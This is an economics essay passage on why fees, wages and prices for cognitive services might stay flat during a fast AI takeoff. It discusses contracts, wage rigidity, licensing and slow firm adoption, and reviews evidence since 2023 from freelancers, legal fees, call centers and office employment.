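Contracts are the simplest reason prices could lag behind a fast takeoff. A company that signs a three-year deal for its support desk in January keeps paying the January price, even if a cheaper service goes on sale in March. Sellers without contracts may still change prices only on fixed dates. A consulting firm, for example, might revise its hourly rates every January. A takeoff that began in February and lasted nine months would end before the firm next changed its rates.

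Employers have their own reasons not to cut pay. A pay cut affects everybody, including the people an employer most wants to keep, who can often find another job easily. Skipping the annual raise causes less trouble but lowers real pay slowly. At 3% inflation, pay frozen for nine months loses only about 2% of its buying power.

A lawyer who finishes reviews faster with AI has little reason to lower their hourly rate, because each hour now gets the client more. But clients who do simple reviews with AI themselves have less work to offer, which pushes the rate down. If the two effects cancel out, the rate stays the same while the number of hours billed falls sharply.

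Some buyers also distrust low prices because they can't judge the work. Suppose a client can buy a contract review for $3,000 from a well-known firm or for $600 from a newcomer that relies on AI. If a missed clause would cost the client $500,000, the $2,400 saving is worth taking only if the newcomer's extra risk of missing one is below about 0.5%. The client has no easy way to find that out, and may take the low price itself as a warning. The newcomer might do better to charge $2,500 and keep the difference. (These figures are illustrative.)

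A seller can also leave the price alone and give the buyer more for it. Goldberg and Hellerstein (2009), in *How Rigid Are Producer Prices?*, cite Dennis Carlton's point that changes in quality or delivery time alter what a buyer really pays. A translation agency that starts delivering in a day instead of a week has in effect cut its price, though the price on its invoices stays the same.

### Three-year contracts and a 40% price cut

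When contracts start at different times, the average price falls slowly even if every new contract is cheaper from the first day. Suppose companies buy a service on three-year contracts, an equal number of contracts come up for renewal each month, and new contracts suddenly cost 40% less. After six months only one contract in six has the new price, so the average is down 6.7%. Until every contract has come up for renewal,

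fall in average price = fall in price of new contracts × time passed ÷ length of contract.

The table compares three-year contracts, one-year contracts and a spot market, where buyers pay the current price each time they buy. The numbers are illustrative.

| Months after the price cut | Three-year contracts | One-year contracts | Spot market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.1% | −3.3% | −40% |
| 6 | −6.7% | −20% | −40% |
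| 9 | −10% | −30% | −40% |
| 12 | −13.3% | −40% | −40% |
| 24 | −26.7% | −40% | −40% |
| 36 | −40% | −40% | −40% |

A takeoff would probably cut prices gradually, which would lengthen the delay. If the price of new contracts fell steadily and was down 40% by the ninth month, the contracts signed over those nine months would be about 20% cheaper on average. They would make up a quarter of all three-year contracts, so the overall average would be down just 5%. That would be hard to tell from ordinary movement, since Goldberg and Hellerstein find that when large US service firms change a price, the typical change is 6.3%.

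### How often prices and pay change

Nakamura and Steinsson, in *Five Facts About Prices*, tracked individual prices in the records behind the US consumer price index. Between 1998 and 2005, leaving out temporary sales, the price of a typical service other than travel changed in 6.1% of months, or about once every 16 months. The figure was 8.7% for all goods and services, or once every 11 months, and 88% for vehicle fuel. Many sellers seem to follow the calendar, since prices change most often in the first quarter and the price of a service is much more likely to change twelve months after its last change.

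If every service price had a 6.1% chance of changing each month, 57% of them would not change during a nine-month takeoff. Many of the others would go up, since 79% of service price changes were increases.

But these are prices that households pay, for things like hospital care, college tuition and haircuts. Goldberg and Hellerstein studied the prices US producers charged from 1987 to 2008, which are closer to the market for cognitive services. They found that service prices changed about every 6.4 months and goods prices about every 5.1. Large service firms changed their prices roughly every six months, while small ones changed theirs roughly every nine and hardly ever cut them.

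Goldberg and Hellerstein also measured how much business runs on contracts, which they define as agreements for several deliveries over more than a month. Contracts cover about a third of all transactions, but 65% in professional consulting and 82% in finance and insurance. They made service prices only slightly stickier, much less than the arithmetic above implies. Services under contract changed price in 11.7% of months and other services in 13.0%, so contract prices lasted only about a month longer between changes.

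However, a price can change often without following the cost of the work. If a three-year contract has a clause that raises the fee with inflation every year, its price counts as changing regularly, even though it would not respond to AI. Such clauses are common enough that supplying figures for them is one of the main purposes of the producer price index. The small effect of contracts in these data is therefore weaker evidence against sticky prices than it looks.

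Sellers change prices more often when they have a strong reason. In *The Price-change Statistics We've Weighted For*, Cotton and Garga extend the consumer price records to 2024 and find that 34% of prices changed in an average month at the height of the 2022 inflation surge, compared with 27% by 2024. But sellers were mostly passing on higher costs, and they may not respond the same way to lower ones. Nakamura and Steinsson found that when inflation rises, price increases become much more frequent, but the frequency of price cuts hardly changes. Goldberg and Hellerstein found that in downturns producers cut prices no more often than usual, but made much bigger cuts. If a fall in the cost of cognitive work had the same effect as a downturn, most fees would stay the same and a few would fall a lot.

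Pay is especially slow to fall. Grigsby, Hurst and Yildirmaz (2021), in *Aggregate Nominal Wage Adjustments*, used payroll records to track base pay, which excludes bonuses. In a given year, only 2% of workers who stayed in the same job had their base pay cut and about 35% had no change, so most got a raise. Cuts were much more common during the Great Recession than in the recovery that followed, according to the 2019 working paper behind the article.

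### If pay cannot fall, jobs can go

An employer that cannot cut pay can still employ fewer people. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the trade-off between pay cuts and job cuts. The paper, from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, sets out scenarios for the US economy up to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. Its model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) make up about 62% of employment, and AI can take over some of their tasks. AI does not directly affect the other occupations, such as construction.

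As AI takes over tasks, employers want fewer cognitive workers at the current wage. At some lower wage they would keep everyone, and actual pay moves toward that level only gradually. The model measures stickiness by how much of the gap is left after a year:

gap left after *t* years = starting gap × ξ^*t*

The number ξ (the Greek letter xi) lies between 0 and 1. At 0, pay adjusts at once. At 0.5, half the gap is left after a year, and at 0.9, 90% is left. Suppose the wage at which employers would keep everyone suddenly fell 40%. After nine months, cognitive pay would be about 19% lower with ξ at 0.5, but only about 4% lower with ξ at 0.9. In the model, these falls are relative to average pay in the economy, so workers would see smaller cuts, or none, if average pay was rising.

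While pay is too high for employers to keep everyone, they cut staff, first by not replacing people who quit. In normal times about 0.63% of cognitive workers quit each month, or roughly 7% a year. Employers who need to cut more than that lay people off. Job openings therefore shrink before layoffs start, and both can happen without any change in pay.

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output is growing 15% a year. Korinek and colleagues ran this scenario with four degrees of stickiness. The table shows the results for cognitive workers in 2030. Without AI, their unemployment rate that year would be 2.9%.

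| Value of ξ | Pay compared with no AI | Employment since mid-2026 | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pay adjusts at once) | −42.2% | −1.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 (their main assumption) | −11.5% | −21.5% | 17.9% |
| 0.75 | −2.9% | −25.9% | 21.7% |
| 0.9 | +2.8% | −28.5% | 24.0% |

In the scenario where pay adjusts most slowly, almost a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed, while those who still have jobs earn slightly more than they would have without AI. Their pay can rise because the wages of other workers go up 21% as those workers become scarce. This raises the average wage, and cognitive pay is slow to fall below that average. Someone who looked only at office workers' salaries would therefore think AI was not harming them.

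In the middle scenario, which Korinek and colleagues call substantial change, pay gives almost no signal even under the main assumption. By 2030 cognitive pay is 0.3% below its path without AI, while unemployment among cognitive workers has risen from 2.9% to 4.5%.

Korinek and colleagues say there is no agreed value for ξ, which measures how sticky pay is. The pay of people who stay in their jobs suggests a value near 0.9. Pay is more flexible for people who change jobs, and workers who lose a job and find another typically earn 10% to 20% less. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.5 because the effect of AI would be large, visible and permanent, and pay becomes less rigid at such times. For example, pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020.

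The model is a poor guide to the timing of a takeoff. Its changes build up over several years, and it leaves out some of the feedback between AI and research that would make a takeoff fast. It also assumes that employers cut their workforce to the size they want within about a month. Real employers have to reorganize the work first, and many have to give notice. If employment changed as slowly as pay, a short takeoff might not show up in either. The model also leaves out sticky prices for services and differences in pay between cognitive jobs, so it cannot show whether a freelancer's fee would fall before a manager's salary.

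Under a contract, too, the quantity of work bought can fall while its price stays the same. Suppose a company pays an outside support desk $5 for each of 100,000 requests a month. If it lets AI answer the easiest 60,000, its monthly bill falls from $500,000 to $200,000, but the desk still charges $5 per request. The supplier can prevent this by insisting on a minimum number of requests, in which case the buyer would pay for work it no longer needs until the contract ended.

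### Where the change would show first

New contracts would show a takeoff much sooner than the average price would. If 360 three-year contracts have evenly spread renewal dates, ten come up for renewal each month. If all ten were renewed at 40% less, that would be very hard to attribute to chance, even though the average over all 360 would have fallen only 1.1%. Discounts for new customers would give the same early warning.

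Those contracts are hard to observe. Companies seldom publish them, and official statistics are not designed to pick out new ones. In the US producer price index, an item is a particular service sold to a particular buyer on particular terms, and a company generally reports its price for about seven years. A discount offered only to new customers would not show up until the statisticians drew a new sample. Companies could also fail to report changes, because the first question on the form is whether the price has changed, and "no" is the easy answer. Nakamura and Steinsson tested this using the anthrax scare of late 2001, when disruption to government mail forced the statisticians to collect prices by phone. Prices changed about as often as in the same months of other years, so the form is probably not a serious problem.

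Cotton and Garga note that in 2024 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics indefinitely suspended outside researchers' access to the consumer price records it collects. Analysts outside the government can still see the published averages but can't check which individual prices moved.

Pay for new employees might be another early sign, since an employer can offer a newcomer less without cutting anyone's pay. Korinek and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which new employees' pay moved almost one for one with productivity, but Grigsby and colleagues found that new employees' base pay was about as flexible as everyone else's. If they are right, salaries in job advertisements would not give much earlier warning than salaries in general.

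Buyers may also push for a lower price before a contract ends. If they know that AI has cut a supplier's costs, they can ask for a share of the saving, and a supplier that wants to be rehired has a reason to agree. Goldberg and Hellerstein cite Carlton's view that contracts are flexible agreements that the two sides renegotiate when they need to. They also describe a study of carmakers, which commit to a parts supplier for four to eight years but place individual orders that last from a few days to a year, and typically renegotiate the price. If support desks and IT services worked that way, a contract that appeared to fix the price for years might delay a price fall by a few months at most.

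A consulting or software contract is harder to reopen on these grounds than a contract for car parts. A carmaker can ask another supplier to quote for the same part, but a client often can't tell how many hours of a consultant's work AI has saved. The contract could include a sharing rule, for example that the client gets half of any saving from automation, but the two sides would still have to agree on the size of the saving. The supplier has better information about it and gains by understating it.

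Shorter contracts avoid this problem. Suppose a one-year contract costs $100 a month, and a buyer expects the price to fall to $60 after a year and stay there. Buying one year at a time would cost an average of $73 a month over three years, so a supplier that wanted a three-year commitment would have to offer a discount of at least 27% today. Prices for long contracts could therefore fall before the AI that justifies the lower price arrives.

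This works only if buyers expect better AI, and few companies that buy support or translation follow AI research closely. Even METR, which does, was surprised by the speed-up at Anthropic. Buyers who expected only steady progress would also want shorter contracts, so a move to one-year terms wouldn't show that a takeoff had begun, though it would make prices react faster.

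## Licensing rules and slow adoption by firms

Cheap AI lowers the price of human work only when a buyer can use it instead of a person. The law forbids this for some tasks, and for most others a firm needs time to reorganize its work. These two obstacles are the fourth premise in the argument for flat prices. They can keep a price from changing even when the AI is available to buy and no contract stands in the way.

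### How a license keeps a price up

A license is a government's permission to do a job, unlike a certification, which a private body awards as proof of skill. The law reserves some tasks for license holders, such as signing audits, representing clients in court and prescribing drugs. AI can make these tasks cheaper for them, but a company without a license can't use the same AI to undercut them.

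Suppose a lawyer charges $1,000 for a court filing that costs $600 to prepare, and AI cuts that cost to $200. In an open market a newcomer could offer the filing for $250, and the lawyer would have to follow. With licensing, the only possible rivals are other lawyers. Some would probably cut their fees, since AI lets each of them take on more clients. But if most of them already have enough work, the fee can stay at $1,000 while the profit on each filing doubles from $400 to $800. (These figures are illustrative.)

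In 2025, 21.6% of employed Americans had a license, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The share varies widely between occupations.

| Occupations | Share with a license |
|---|---|
| Health care practitioners and technicians | 71.3% |
| Legal | 59.8% |
| Education and libraries | 48.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 19.1% |
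| Business and financial operations | 17.3% |
| Office and administrative support | 8.9% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.4% |

About a quarter of workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs have a license, and nearly half of those license holders work in health care or education. Even a quarter overstates how many workers licensing protects, because some people hold a license that their current job doesn't require.

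Licensed workers earn more, according to official 2018 data in Dhar's *Professional Certifications and Licenses Increase Earnings and Reduce Unemployment, New Data Shows*. This comparison can't prove that licenses raise pay, since many licensed jobs also require long schooling. But a 2013 study by the economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger controlled for differences such as education and still found that a license was associated with about 18% higher pay.

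That 18% premium reflects protection from competition with unlicensed people. If an unlicensed person would do a task for $100, a license holder can charge about $118. If AI would do it for $10, the same rule protects a much larger price gap, and clients have much more reason to look for a way around the rule.

### The work around the signature

Most of the hours behind a licensed service go into tasks that do not legally require a license. A lawyer must sign the court filing, but the firm can have anyone find the documents, check the dates and type up the interviews. Unlicensed workers can also handle a doctor's notes and billing, or the bookkeeping before an audit. A law firm that buys document review from an outside company can switch to AI and pay far less while charging its own clients the same fee. Lawyers' fees would not show the change, but the prices the firm pays its suppliers might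 fall early.

Regulators have also begun to open some of the reserved work to AI. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts through the courts. Its simplest reminder letter costs £2. Human solicitors remain accountable for the work, and the AI may not propose case law. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for common drugs for $4 each. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

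Both openings are narrow, and other regulators would have to approve their own, which could easily take longer than a nine-month takeoff. But rules can change fast when governments are under pressure. In the spring of 2020, within weeks of the pandemic's arrival, many US states let doctors licensed in other states treat local patients by video.

Licensing can explain why lawyers' and doctors' fees might stay flat during a fast takeoff. It explains much less about programming, customer support and translation, where few people need a license. Whether wages and prices stay flat there depends on how slowly firms adopt AI, and an early change in just one of these services would be enough to reveal a takeoff.

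### From a subscription to a redesigned job

An insurer that wants AI to handle claims might go through five steps. The times here are illustrative.

1. **Access** (one month). The insurer picks a supplier and agrees on terms.
2. **Security review** (two months). Its lawyers and technicians check where customers' data will go and what the AI may change.
3. **Integration** (three months). Programmers connect the AI to the claims database, the payment system and the archive.
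4. **Redesign** (six months). Managers decide which claims the AI settles alone, who checks the rest and who answers for mistakes.
5. **Retraining** (three months). Staff learn to supervise the AI and handle the harder cases.

The process takes 15 months, and most of the savings come near the end. Suppose that after the first two steps, each of the insurer's 60 claims handlers saves half an hour a day by using a chatbot. That is 30 hours a day, nearly four people's work, but no one is idle. The insurer can't cut its costs until it reassigns the claims during the redesign.

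Workers also get less out of AI without training. Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that many participants in controlled studies are told to use the tool and trained to apply it. Those studies may therefore overstate the productivity gains when a firm simply hands out subscriptions.

Firms that adopt AI can do worse before they do better. McElheran et al. (2025) found early losses among firms that adopted industrial AI between 2017 and 2021, and the losses varied a lot with a firm's age, strategy and practices. Large established firms led adoption but faced higher adjustment costs than newcomers.

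### How many firms use AI, and how much

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any part of their work. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% by November 1, 2026, according to the series reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In October 2026, an executive order led the bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its wording (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share slipped from 24.6% to 24.2% in the first survey with the new wording, so the change seems to have had little effect.

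Bigger firms use AI more. In Willison's chart, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use it, averaged over six surveys to early October. Use also varies by sector. In May the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put it at 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail.

Other surveys give far higher figures. Allen (2026) compares three from late 2025 in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These can all be roughly right because a count of firms weights small and large firms equally, and firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers. The employment-based figures matter more for wages, but access to AI is a weak form of adoption,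 and only 12% of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week.

Most use of AI is still shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 57% of firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US executives and found that adoption at most firms consisted mainly of subscriptions. In Germany, Schlenker, Tisch and Wischniewski (2026) found that 64% of employees used AI tools but only 20% used them frequently. Most smaller EU companies that use AI or automated management tools call their use limited and experimental, according to *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

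A few firms could also transform their work during a takeoff without noticeably raising the share of firms that use AI. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled between January and August 2026, while the share of US firms using AI rose only from about 18% to 23%. Consumers and foreign buyers account for some of the difference, but existing customers were probably also using AI much more heavily.

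Firms' adoption of AI has not responded much to faster AI progress so far. TechInformed reports on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compares firms' plans for using AI with what they did six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before during those months, yet firms adopted AI at roughly the pace they had planned.

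### What executives have noticed

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, more than 90% of executives saw no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% saw none on productivity, measured as sales per employee. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Even if those forecasts are right, a 0.7% fall in employment over three years would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

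The Census Bureau found similar results in a much broader group of firms. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 95.7% of businesses saw no effect from AI on their total employment over six months, with the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Most of these firms did not use AI, so the figure partly reflects low adoption.

Denmark offers a better test of what happens after adoption. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots and that workers reported benefits. Yet official records showed about zero effect on earnings and hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out large changes.

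Some surveys are more positive. Among small US firms that use AI, 71% reported higher productivity in a Federal Reserve survey described in PrincetonInfo's *Census Bureau*. In the four-country survey, executives at no more than about 16% of firms using AI noticed an effect. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. A bookkeeper who finishes by three o'clock feels more productive, but sales per employee don't change until the firm finds more customers or employs fewer bookkeepers. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni (2026) finds that AI adoption is associated with higher labor productivity, which may be partly because productive firms adopt AI first.

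The exceptions suggest that redesigning operations matters most. Only 2% of firms in the Census Bureau's working paper reported cutting jobs because of AI. Cuts were more common where AI had spread across more business functions and where firms had invested in changing their operations. After accounting for both factors, the researchers found no significant link between cuts and workers' use of AI for individual tasks.

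These surveys mostly cover the period before the much stronger models of 2026, and they can't show how firms would respond to AI that does a whole job.

### Why past technologies took decades

Earlier technologies also took decades to raise measured productivity. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who noted that steam took nearly 50 years to show up in US productivity figures. After the invention of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine, productivity grew slowly for about 25 years before it sped up, and the same happened over about 25 years in the computer era.

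When firms adopt a new technology, measured productivity can fall at first and rise later, a pattern called the productivity J-curve. To use the technology well, firms have to develop new processes and train people, and statisticians count little of this as investment. Suppose a firm of 100 people takes five of them off their usual work for a year to redesign it. Output falls by 5%, so productivity appears to drop although the firm has built something valuable. Later the new processes raise output with no matching investment on record, and productivity appears to grow faster than it really does. The J-curve is a measurement error, but the spending behind it also affects prices. A firm that is still redesigning its work pays for the old way of working and the new one at once, so it has little room to charge less.

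The first stage may be shorter for AI. Baslandze and colleagues found a delay like those of past technologies, but the typical firm spent little extra on equipment, unlike in earlier waves. Firms that don't need a new factory could move faster. Alternatively, they may have bought AI subscriptions and postponed the expensive part of adoption.

Moll and Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that long lags will persist, even though they think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening. They consider 4–5% annual growth, already very high for a rich country, a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Growth of 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich after 15 years, and 16.6% would make them ten times as rich. Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

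Moll and Imas think double-digit growth needs five things at once. AI must automate work quickly across the whole economy, people must keep spending heavily on what it automates, and there must be both buyers for the extra output and firms investing to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must also not destroy much value, and automated research must make technology advance explosively. They doubt that all five will hold, because some jobs are messy, some services depend on a personal relationship, and some goods need scarce physical materials.

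Growth can be slow, however, even when prices fall sharply. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of a cognitive service falls 90% and people buy twice as much of it. Spending on it drops by 80%, so it becomes a small part of the economy, and making it even cheaper adds little to growth. The second condition could fail in this way. Of the five conditions, only the first, fast automation across the economy, bears directly on whether buyers adopt AI quickly enough for prices to move.

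Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that in the past, about 2% of the tasks not yet automated became automated each year. At that rate, automating half of the remaining tasks would take 34 years, and at ten times that rate it would take about three. The estimate is rough because they measured the rate with an AI research tool, and they planned to improve the measurement. It covers physical work as well as office work.

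### When the client does the work itself

Adoption can also go unrecorded in prices, because clients who do the work themselves with AI no longer buy the service. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* gives the example of a basic will, whose price fell from $400 to $150 over about 30 years and which AI can now draft for around $0.50. A lawyer may keep charging $150 while some clients use AI instead.

The average fee can even rise. Suppose a law office sells 80 simple wills a year at $150 and 20 complicated ones at $1,000, an average of $320. If clients write 70 of the simple wills themselves, the office sells 30 wills at an average of $717, and its income falls by a third. Neither price has changed. An index that follows the same service over time would be flat, while a survey of average fees would show them more than doubling. (The office is hypothetical.)

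Licensing gives professionals little protection from AI because it mostly restricts who may sell a service. People can generally write their own wills or argue their own cases, so lawyers could lose much of their simplest work to clients using AI, even if the law still barred every unlicensed competitor.

SemiAnalysis also considers a company that pays an outside provider $10,000 for a personnel service. If the company switches to an AI provider that charges the same price, the human work disappears but spending stays the same. If its own staff do the work with $10 of AI, $9,990 of spending disappears too. Neither change would appear in a price series. The second would appear in the number of purchases, and both would appear in the old provider's payroll.

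But clients' option of doing the work themselves should eventually lower what sellers can charge. A client who needs two hours to prepare a will, and values that time at $50 an hour, would pay a lawyer about $100 to do it, plus something for the assurance that it is right. To keep such clients at $150, the lawyer would have to persuade them that the assurance was worth about $50.

### Whether stronger AI would shorten the wait

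A better AI model can remove some delays in adoption, as better tractors did. According to an account published by the research institute AEI, early tractors suited only narrow uses, and tractors spread to the Corn Belt only later, once cheap and versatile ones such as the Farmall arrived. Part of what looked like slow adoption was farmers waiting for a machine that could do their work.

AI would save the insurer the most time on integration, because an agent that can operate ordinary software the way an employee does needs no special connection to each database. Even if integration fell from three months to a week, the process would still take about 12 months. An AI could also draft the new procedures and training material. But managers would still have to decide who is responsible for a wrong payment, and an agent that can change customers' records needs a more careful security review than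 a chatbot that drafts letters.

New firms could avoid most of the redesign. A startup that handles claims with AI and a few specialists has no old process to redesign, and an insurer that hires it only has to hand over the files. The startup must still win the insurer's trust, but a handful of new contracts at much lower prices would show that something had changed. Garfield.Law, a new firm, got past the licensing barrier as well.

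AI has also spread faster than earlier technologies, at least among individuals. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run the survey of workers that Allen uses, found in 2024 that nearly 40% of US adults had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. The internet took two years to reach about 20%, and the personal computer took three. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely* recounts that electricity came into use in the 1890s and overtook steam only around 1920. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* argues that generative AI will continue to spread faster than earlier technologies as it moves through the economy.

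The comparison somewhat favors AI, because trying a chatbot takes a minute on a computer someone already owns, while a household in 1985 had to buy the machine. The speed of adoption also depends on more than the technology. Nielsen's *AI Use in the Real World* reports that 43% of US workers used generative AI at work in early 2026, against an average of 32% in six European countries. Workers in all seven countries could use much the same models, so employers, rules and habits must account for a good part of the gap, and a stronger model would not by itself remove these differences.

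Even fast adoption might not lower pay at first. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) presents a model in which mental and physical work depend on each other, as teaching materials depend on a teacher and a classroom. More intelligence therefore adds less and less, however quickly AI improves. In the baseline simulation, wages rise while AI takes over the first mental tasks and fall only later, as people crowd into physical work. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise for as long as mental work is being automated and then level off.

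How long buyers take will also depend on what they did before the takeoff. An insurer that had finished all five steps could put a better model into the same process within weeks, unless the model was so much better that the process no longer made sense. In early November 2026, only a quarter of US businesses said they had recently used AI in any function, so most would probably start at the first step.

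## What prices, wages and hiring have shown since 2023

Since 2023 the price of most human cognitive work has held steady or risen, while hiring has weakened. Some freelancers and translators have earned less, but their losses began years before October 2025, when measured progress at Anthropic started to speed up. No price or wage series clearly turned downward after that date.

The evidence since 2023 is only a partial test of the flat-price argument, because a fast takeoff had apparently not begun by late 2026. It covers almost four years of strong AI progress, with a faster pace at one leading company in the final year. Most fees and salaries stayed flat or rose over those years, as the argument predicts, but the amount of work that clients and employers bought sometimes changed quickly.

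### Freelancers and translators

Freelance writing was among the first markets affected. The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared Upwork freelancers whose work ChatGPT could do, such as copy editors, with those in less affected fields. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the first group lost about 2% of its monthly contracts and 5% of its monthly earnings relative to the second, so its relative earnings per contract fell by about 3%. Freelancers with strong records did no better than the rest, and may have done worse.

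Demand fell much further than pay. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding jobs on a large freelance site fell 21% relative to jobs that rely more on manual skills. The remaining jobs were more complex and paid more, so the average budget for a writing job rose even as postings fell.

Clients changed what they bought within eight months because they had no long contracts to wait out and no departments to reorganize. A market that adjusts this quickly could show the effects of a nine-month takeoff, but an outsider would have to watch the number of jobs, because a 3% fall in pay per contract would be easy to miss.

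Translators were losing work to machines long before chatbots. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared US regions with different levels of Google Translate use between 2010 and 2023. For each extra percentage point of use, the number of translators grew about 0.7 percentage points more slowly, which adds up to roughly 28,000 jobs never created. In early 2024, the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members. Of the translators who answered, 36% said they had already lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and the answers don't show how far fees fell. Fees for some translation had probably fallen well before AI progress sped up.

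### Legal and accounting fees

Lawyers' fees, by contrast, have risen. Legal services cost 7.5% more in March 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index*, which tracks what US firms charge. More than half of the increase came in January 2026, when many firms revise their rates. Fees rose 4.7% that month, after rising 2.7% between January and December 2025.

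Corporate clients saw some of the biggest increases in legal fees. Fees for business and commercial legal work rose 9.0% between December 2025 and April 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026). Fees for labor and employment law rose 5.0% over the same period. Since December 2014, when both of the bureau's series begin, fees for commercial work have more than doubled, while fees for employment work have risen by less than half.

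General inflation explains part of the rise. Producer prices as a whole rose 6.5% in the year to October 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Producer Price Index up 6.5 percent for the year ended October 2026*), though energy accounted for a good deal of the summer's increases. Excluding food, energy and the margins of shops and wholesalers, producer prices rose 4.7% in the year to August (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Producer Price Indexes*, 2026). Legal fees were still rising that month.

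Higher hourly fees don't prove that AI has had no effect on legal work, because an index of hourly rates doesn't measure how many hours lawyers bill. If a lawyer used AI to review a contract in four hours instead of ten and raised the hourly rate by 7.5%, the client's bill would still fall by 57%.

The best evidence on accountants is a Danish study that found AI chatbots had about zero effect on earnings and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2024 across 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, legal professionals, customer support specialists and software developers. They used official records through December 2024 to compare workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect, and the overall estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%.

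Pay could have changed, since most of these workers negotiate with their employer every year. It may have stayed the same partly because the gains were small. In *Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported that chatbots saved workers about 3% of their time on average and that little of this gain reached their wages.

However, if chatbots lowered pay equally for everyone in an occupation, comparing users with non-users would not detect the effect. The Danish records also end ten months before Anthropic's speed-up began.

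### Customer support and outsourcing

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, tracks worldwide call center headcount at the end of each quarter since 2009. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62. It is now 5.3% below its December 2023 peak.

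Revelio Labs says that the decline started in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, though the timing alone doesn't show that chatbots caused it. Data from middle-income countries gives some support for a link. Call center jobs there used to grow in step with other office jobs, but after ChatGPT's release they stalled or declined while other white-collar work kept growing.

A drop of 5.3% over roughly two and a half years is slow, given how much cheaper AI is supposed to be. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 when a person answers and pennies when an AI agent does. The essay attributes the slow change to the technology, which wasn't yet good enough, and mentions companies that dismissed their call center staff and soon hired them back. Customers' preference for talking to a person also slowed the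 change.

The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%, and the call center operator TP is aiming to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. Clients would see lower prices only to the extent that suppliers passed these savings on.

Workers who leave call centers can lose or gain income without any change in what call centers pay, so a wage series for call centers would miss these changes. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the people who move from call centers to other jobs end up in other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less money. Only 10.8% reach technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%.

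Outsourced office work is still growing in the Philippines, one of its biggest sellers. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the country's IT and business services industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025. In 2024, the industry reported 1.82 million workers and $38 billion. Revenue per worker was about $21,000 in both years. It would probably have fallen if foreign clients had forced fees down sharply.

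The price per task could fall without changing revenue per worker, for example if AI let each agent handle 20% more calls and the fee per call fell by a sixth. Call centers could also be declining worldwide while the Philippine industry grows, because that industry does much more than answer phones and companies in rich countries may be moving work there as they cut staff at home.

### The missing office jobs

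The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (around 4.5%) fewer than it would have if employment had followed its trend from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes this finding, which comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organizations that study work.

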